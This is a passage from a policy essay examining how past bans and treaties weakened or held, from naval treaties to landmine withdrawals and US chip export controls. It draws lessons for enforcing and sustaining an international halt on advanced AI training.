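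A government could also break the ban openly by expelling the inspectors from a declared data centre. With 100,000 H100s already running there, it could finish the same model in 29 days. Everyone would know about the violation on the first day, but a coalition that took a month to decide how to respond would be too late. The coalition would need to agree on its response beforehand.

The MIRI draft would allow devices that switch chips off remotely when inspectors can't confirm how the chips are being used. These devices could work within minutes, unless the owner had found a way to disable them. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give the coalition much more time, since Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep monitored chips running because the chips have civilian benefits, and they are optimistic that strong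 verification and political will would be enough.

Penalties that arrive too late to stop one violator may still discourage others. A company would have little reason to risk its licence for a model it could never legally sell. But a government might accept years of sanctions if it expected the model to protect it from its enemies, as North Korea did for nuclear weapons.

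## How bans weaken over time

A ban on advanced AI would fail if the governments behind it lost interest, even if penalties were quick and certain. Scher and colleagues think the halt in the MIRI draft treaty might have to last for decades, while researchers learn how to build superintelligence safely. Most of the leaders who agreed to it would leave office long before it ended. Earlier bans have weakened because enforcers changed their minds, rivals built what the rules didn't cover, members left in response to a new threat, companies won exceptions, or users found other supplies. Some bans, however, have become stricter over time.

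### The rearmament of Japan and West Germany

American occupation officials drafted Japan's post-war constitution in February 1946, and it took effect on 3 May 1947. In Article 9, Japan renounced war and promised never to maintain "land, sea, and air forces". The United States had troops all over Japan to enforce the promise.

American policy changed within about three years. After North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, began moving his divisions from Japan to Korea. On 8 July he authorised, and in effect ordered, the Japanese government to set up a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men. American officers trained the men and gave them rifles, machine guns and eventually tanks, which the Japanese government called "special vehicles". In July 1954 the force became part of the new Self-Defense Forces.

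The US government wanted Japan to have a much larger army. In October 1953 it asked for about 325,000 ground troops, and the Japanese negotiators offered 180,000. A month later Vice President Richard Nixon said in Tokyo that the United States had made a mistake by disarming Japan. Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida argued for keeping the army small, citing voters' dislike of rearmament and Article 9, the ban that US officials had written.

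The Allies had also agreed in 1945 to disarm Germany completely. In September 1950 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the British and French foreign ministers that he wanted German troops to help defend Western Europe against the Soviet Union. The French government proposed a European army in which Germans would serve under joint command, but the French parliament rejected the treaty to create it in August 1954. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955 and appointed the first 101 volunteers to its new armed forces that November. The Soviet Union armed East Germany too.

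Both countries got their armies back without cheating, because the former enforcers wanted their help against a new enemy. After an AI war, two victors might close a defeated country's data centres together and later fall out. Each would then be tempted to reopen the ones it controlled.

West Germany did keep a narrower promise not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and the two German states repeated it in 1990 before they reunited. NATO's protection made this promise much easier to keep. A coalition that wanted a defeated country to do without advanced AI might likewise have to protect it from countries that still had the technology.

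### The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

On 6 February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to end a race in building battleships. For every five tons of battleships the United States and Britain could each keep, Japan could keep three, and France and Italy somewhat less than two each. New battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the five countries agreed not to build any for ten years.

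The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, which were smaller warships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to eight inches. All five navies began building cruisers close to the maximum size. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this. In April 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London to cap their cruisers, with separate allowances for ships with guns above 6.1 inches and ships with smaller guns. Japan had used up its allowance for the larger guns, so it designed the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns that it could later replace. Japan fitted the ships with eight-inch guns in 1939 and 1940, when the limits no longer applied.

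Japan's chief delegate in Washington, Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, had accepted the smaller share because he thought Japan could not win a building race with the United States. Many other officers found the ratio insulting, and they gained influence after the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931. The Washington treaty required two years' notice to leave. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, walked out of another naval conference in January 1936 and was free of all the limits at the end of that year. Its navy had begun designing the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in 1934, and started building it in November 1937.

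The treaties held back the battleship race for about 14 years and saved their members a lot of money. But they moved the competition to other types of ship and gave Japan time to prepare for the treaties' end. A ban on AI training could similarly lead governments to spend more on permitted chips, on running existing models for longer and on small autonomous weapons. Some of this spending would be harmless, but a government with a large stock of permitted chips could train a forbidden model soon after leaving the ban.

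### Withdrawals from the landmine and cluster munitions treaties

Five countries, all neighbours of Russia, left the Mine Ban Treaty within eight weeks of one another. They were the first to leave since it took effect in 1999.

| Country | Treaty | Notice | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
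| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The governments gave similar reasons. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that security in Eastern Europe had "fundamentally deteriorated", according to Ukrinform's *Poland, Baltic States pulling from anti-personnel landmines convention*. Finland needed the mines for its defence, its Ministry for Foreign Affairs explained in *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025). Russia had never joined the treaty, so its neighbours had given up a weapon that Russia kept. They accepted this while an invasion seemed unlikely, and changed their minds after Russia's full-scale attack on Ukraine.

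The treaty lost only a small share of its members. Five countries left and three joined, which leaves 162 members, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. But the countries that left plan to make or buy mines in large numbers. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania would also start production, in cooperation with Finland.

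Landmines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty. The withdrawals did not cause the increase, as the first three took effect only in the last week of 2025.

Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty, because the treaty does not allow a country to withdraw during a war. In July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend" the treaty instead. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) recounts that the other members ruled that the treaty does not allow this either. The National reports that Ukraine has been making and using mines anyway. The strict exit rule kept Ukraine a member but did not make it comply. The treaty's influence on non-members also weakened. The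 United States never joined but had limited its own use of mines, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits in December 2025.

Lithuania was also the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) found no confirmed use by any member since governments adopted that convention in 2008, so a treaty can lose a member while the others keep obeying it. In July 2026 Lithuania's political parties agreed to lift the constitution's ban on nuclear weapons, according to CNA's *Lithuania moves to end nuclear weapon ban as 'situation getting worse'* (2026).

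An AI ban might not survive the departure of the United States or China, even though the Mine Ban Treaty survived the loss of five of its 166 members. Suppose each country able to build advanced AI has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaving each year. If there are two such countries, the chance that both are still members after 20 years is 67 per cent (0.99⁴⁰). If there are ten, the chance that all remain is 13 per cent (0.99²⁰⁰). In practice the decisions would not be independent, because once one country left, others would probably follow, as Russia's neighbours did in leaving the Mine Ban Treaty.

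### American controls on chips for China

The US government has loosened its controls on AI chips for China several times since 2022, but it has also tightened them.

| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Agrees to let H20 sales resume | Looser |
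| November 2025 | Suspends a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year | Looser |
| December 2025 | Announces that it will allow H200 sales | Looser |
| January 2026 | Begins to review H200 licences case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

Nvidia responded to the early limits by designing chips that just met them. The A800 and H800 had slower links between chips than the A100 and H100. Rules issued in 2023 restricted both new chips, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes those rules as closing loopholes. Nvidia then offered the H20, which did arithmetic much more slowly than an H100 but had more memory, so it was still good at running models.

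When the US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said deliveries would resume after an agreement with the Trump administration, according to Caixin Global (2025). That December Trump allowed sales of the H200, which does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the government would receive a payment in return. The payment gave it a financial interest in the exports it was supposed to restrict.

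The January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), set conditions for these sales. An independent American laboratory had to test samples of the chips, buyers had to screen their own customers, and shipments of each product to China could not exceed half of that product's shipments to American customers. This cap protects American supply, but it lets exports to China grow whenever American purchases do.

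Legal exceptions can matter more than smuggling. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated how much new AI computing power the United States would gain in 2026 for every unit that China gained. The ratio would be 31 to 1 with no exports and no smuggling, and about 12 to 1 if smugglers took 4 per cent of the chips that American companies planned to make. If the government allowed Nvidia to sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its newer Blackwell chips, the ratio would fall to about 4 to 1. The institute opposed those sales. The government has not approved them, so the last figure is hypothetical.

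China's preference for domestic chips has limited the effect of the H200 decision. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That many chips would fill 30 of the 20,000-chip clusters in the earlier example. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips but gave no reason.

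The November rule also has exceptions. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a foreign data centre may provide Chinese companies with computing power up to a limit before its chip supplier needs a licence. That limit works out at roughly 760 H100s, enough to reach the MIRI draft's upper training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 38 days at the cautious rate used earlier. The rule also exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose posts or products to show to users.

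Trump suggested in November that Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Releasing older chips makes some sense for a policy meant to keep the United States ahead, but it would ruin a ban with a fixed training limit, because those chips could still train a forbidden model.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

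Companies have loosened voluntary limits under similar pressure. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. It dropped this pledge in a new policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under that policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had changed its safety framework in April 2025 to let it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

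Both companies had a reasonable argument, since a developer that stops alone loses business and influence while its competitors continue. A treaty is meant to prevent this by binding everyone at once. But a government that suspected others of cheating would face the same choice as these companies, and could change its policy almost as easily if the treaty had no effective penalties.

### Alcohol Prohibition in the United States

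From 17 January 1920 the US Constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Congress let doctors prescribe whiskey and clergy use wine. Households could make fruit juice and cider, which often fermented. Smugglers brought spirits from Canada and the Caribbean, and criminals turned industrial alcohol into drinks.

Illegal alcohol sales were not reliably recorded, so in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991) the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel used other data to estimate consumption: deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis. Consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level at first, then rose to 60 to 70 per cent over the next several years. Federal spending on enforcement roughly tripled during the 1920s, so a shrinking budget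 does not explain the rise.

These estimates are rough, because arrests depend on policing as well as drinking. Many states had also banned alcohol before 1920, so the national ban did not cause all of the early fall. The later figures still suggest that Prohibition reduced drinking by about a third. It ended in December 1933, during the Depression, when many voters associated it with organised crime and governments wanted the tax revenue.

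Prohibition reduced drinking much more in its first year than in later years. An AI ban could follow the same pattern, because companies could close their services in a day, while users would need longer to find copies of open-weight models and hardware to run them on. Training new frontier models should recover more slowly than using existing ones, if at all, because people can't make AI chips at home as they could alcohol.

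### Bans that lasted or grew stronger

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer. At first they agreed only to halve their use of certain CFCs, gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, and to freeze their use of some related chemicals. In 1990 they decided to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries forward to 1996. Every UN member has joined, and they have eliminated about 99 per cent of the chemicals on the treaty's original list and its extensions.

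It helped that chemical companies developed substitutes, poorer countries received money and extra time, and members stopped trading in the banned chemicals with countries that had not joined. Members can also tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the change binds even those that voted against it.

The Protocol also survived serious cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced a large part of the rise to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and global emissions were already falling sharply by 2019. Scientists could detect the gas in the air far from the factories, without needing permission to enter them, but a secret training run leaves no comparable trace.

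Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have also strengthened it. In 2018 they gave its inspectors the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, over Russian objections. The next year they added the Novichok family of nerve agents, one of which had been used in an attack in the English city of Salisbury, to the list of controlled chemicals. Syria's violations showed the convention's limits, but no country has withdrawn from it.

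In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. North Korea is the only country to have left the non-proliferation treaty. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger inspection agreement because it had missed Iraq's secret programme.

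All three agreements gave most members something in return: substitutes for CFCs, the removal of a weapon that armies could manage without, or civilian nuclear technology and, in many cases, an ally's protection. Members could also improve the rules without negotiating a new treaty. It is hard to know how much these features helped, because governments may have written strong rules only where they already wanted a ban. Advanced AI has no close substitute, although continued access to existing models would be a partial one.

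### Design choices and their costs

A ban with an end date is easier to accept, but its members can prepare for that date, as the Japanese navy did. The non-proliferation treaty began with a 25-year term, and members had to decide near its end whether to extend it. By then most countries had built their defence policies around the treaty. An AI ban could instead continue by default, with a review every few years, but reluctant governments may not join a ban that has no clear end.

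A ban needs adjustable limits because of threshold drift, but members can also raise them. In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed another naval treaty, with a clause that let them build larger ships if a country outside the treaty did. By June 1938 they had used the clause to raise the limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. A safer rule would let a majority tighten the limits but require unanimity to loosen them, although some governments might refuse to join on those terms.

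The US government put its chip rules into force before public comment had ended, partly to prevent stockpiling, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024). A coalition could lower a limit just as quickly, but it would make more mistakes and annoy the companies whose cooperation it needed.

Members have more reason to stay in a ban that allows them some benefits, such as the continued use of existing AI and shared access to computing in the MIRI draft. But these benefits can also help a country cheat. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Data centres that ran medical software would similarly preserve the chips and skills that a forbidden project would need.

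A country can leave the non-proliferation treaty with three months' notice and the Mine Ban Treaty with six. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice and would make the departing country surrender its chips. A government leaving to build advanced AI would almost certainly refuse to hand them over, but its refusal would be a clear warning to other countries and give them grounds to act. The notice period would be useful only if inspectors stayed in the data centres, because a large site could finish a forbidden model long before the 12 months were up. Such harsh terms might also discourage countries from joining, or lead members to stay and cheat.

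Conditions for lifting the ban also affect whether members obey it. In 1991 the UN Security Council promised to end its embargo on Iraqi exports once Iraq had disarmed. In March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that Washington did not agree that disarmament would be enough to end the embargo, which gave Iraq less reason to cooperate with inspectors. An AI treaty could name a scientific panel to judge whether developers could control more powerful systems, and allow larger training runs in stages if the panel approved. Governments and companies would put heavy pressure on the panel, but without it, each government would decide for itself when the danger had passed.

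### Early signs of weakening

An observer could measure several of these changes before a ban collapsed.

| Sign | What to measure | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions multiply | Licences approved and days taken per licence | H200 sales to China |
| Political support shrinks | Countries endorsing each new statement | Military AI summits: more than 60 in 2024, 35 at the next |
| Members prepare to leave | Ministers' statements and parliamentary votes | Baltic states: nine months from joint statement to exit |
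| Rivals build up to the limit | Permitted chips per country, clusters just below 16 H100s | Cruisers just below 10,000 tons |
| Enforcers hesitate | Months between a finding and a penalty | Iran: more than four years before UN sanctions |
| Enforcers lose capacity | Inspectors employed, visits made | Inspections in Germany in the 1920s |
| Evasion becomes easier | Markup on smuggled chips | Resale prices in China |
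| The limit drifts | Test scores of the best model trained legally | Small models that beat older, larger ones |

Licensing may be the easiest to track if the government publishes its decisions. In the United States, outsiders have had to rely partly on leaks. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said the head of export controls had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. If they are right, published average approval times would have revealed the change in policy without a leak.

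Some of these measures, like the markup on smuggled chips, are ambiguous. If inspectors report more violations, cheating may have increased, or the inspectors may have become better at finding it. Several indicators moving in the same direction would be much stronger evidence than one.

Governments may also hide bad news about a ban they support. Campaigners against landmines publish their own yearly report, now in its 28th edition, and criticised Ukraine in it despite wide sympathy for the country's defence. An independent monitor for AI could use company accounts, trade statistics and satellite images, but it would need access to the coalition's chip records to notice many of the smaller changes.
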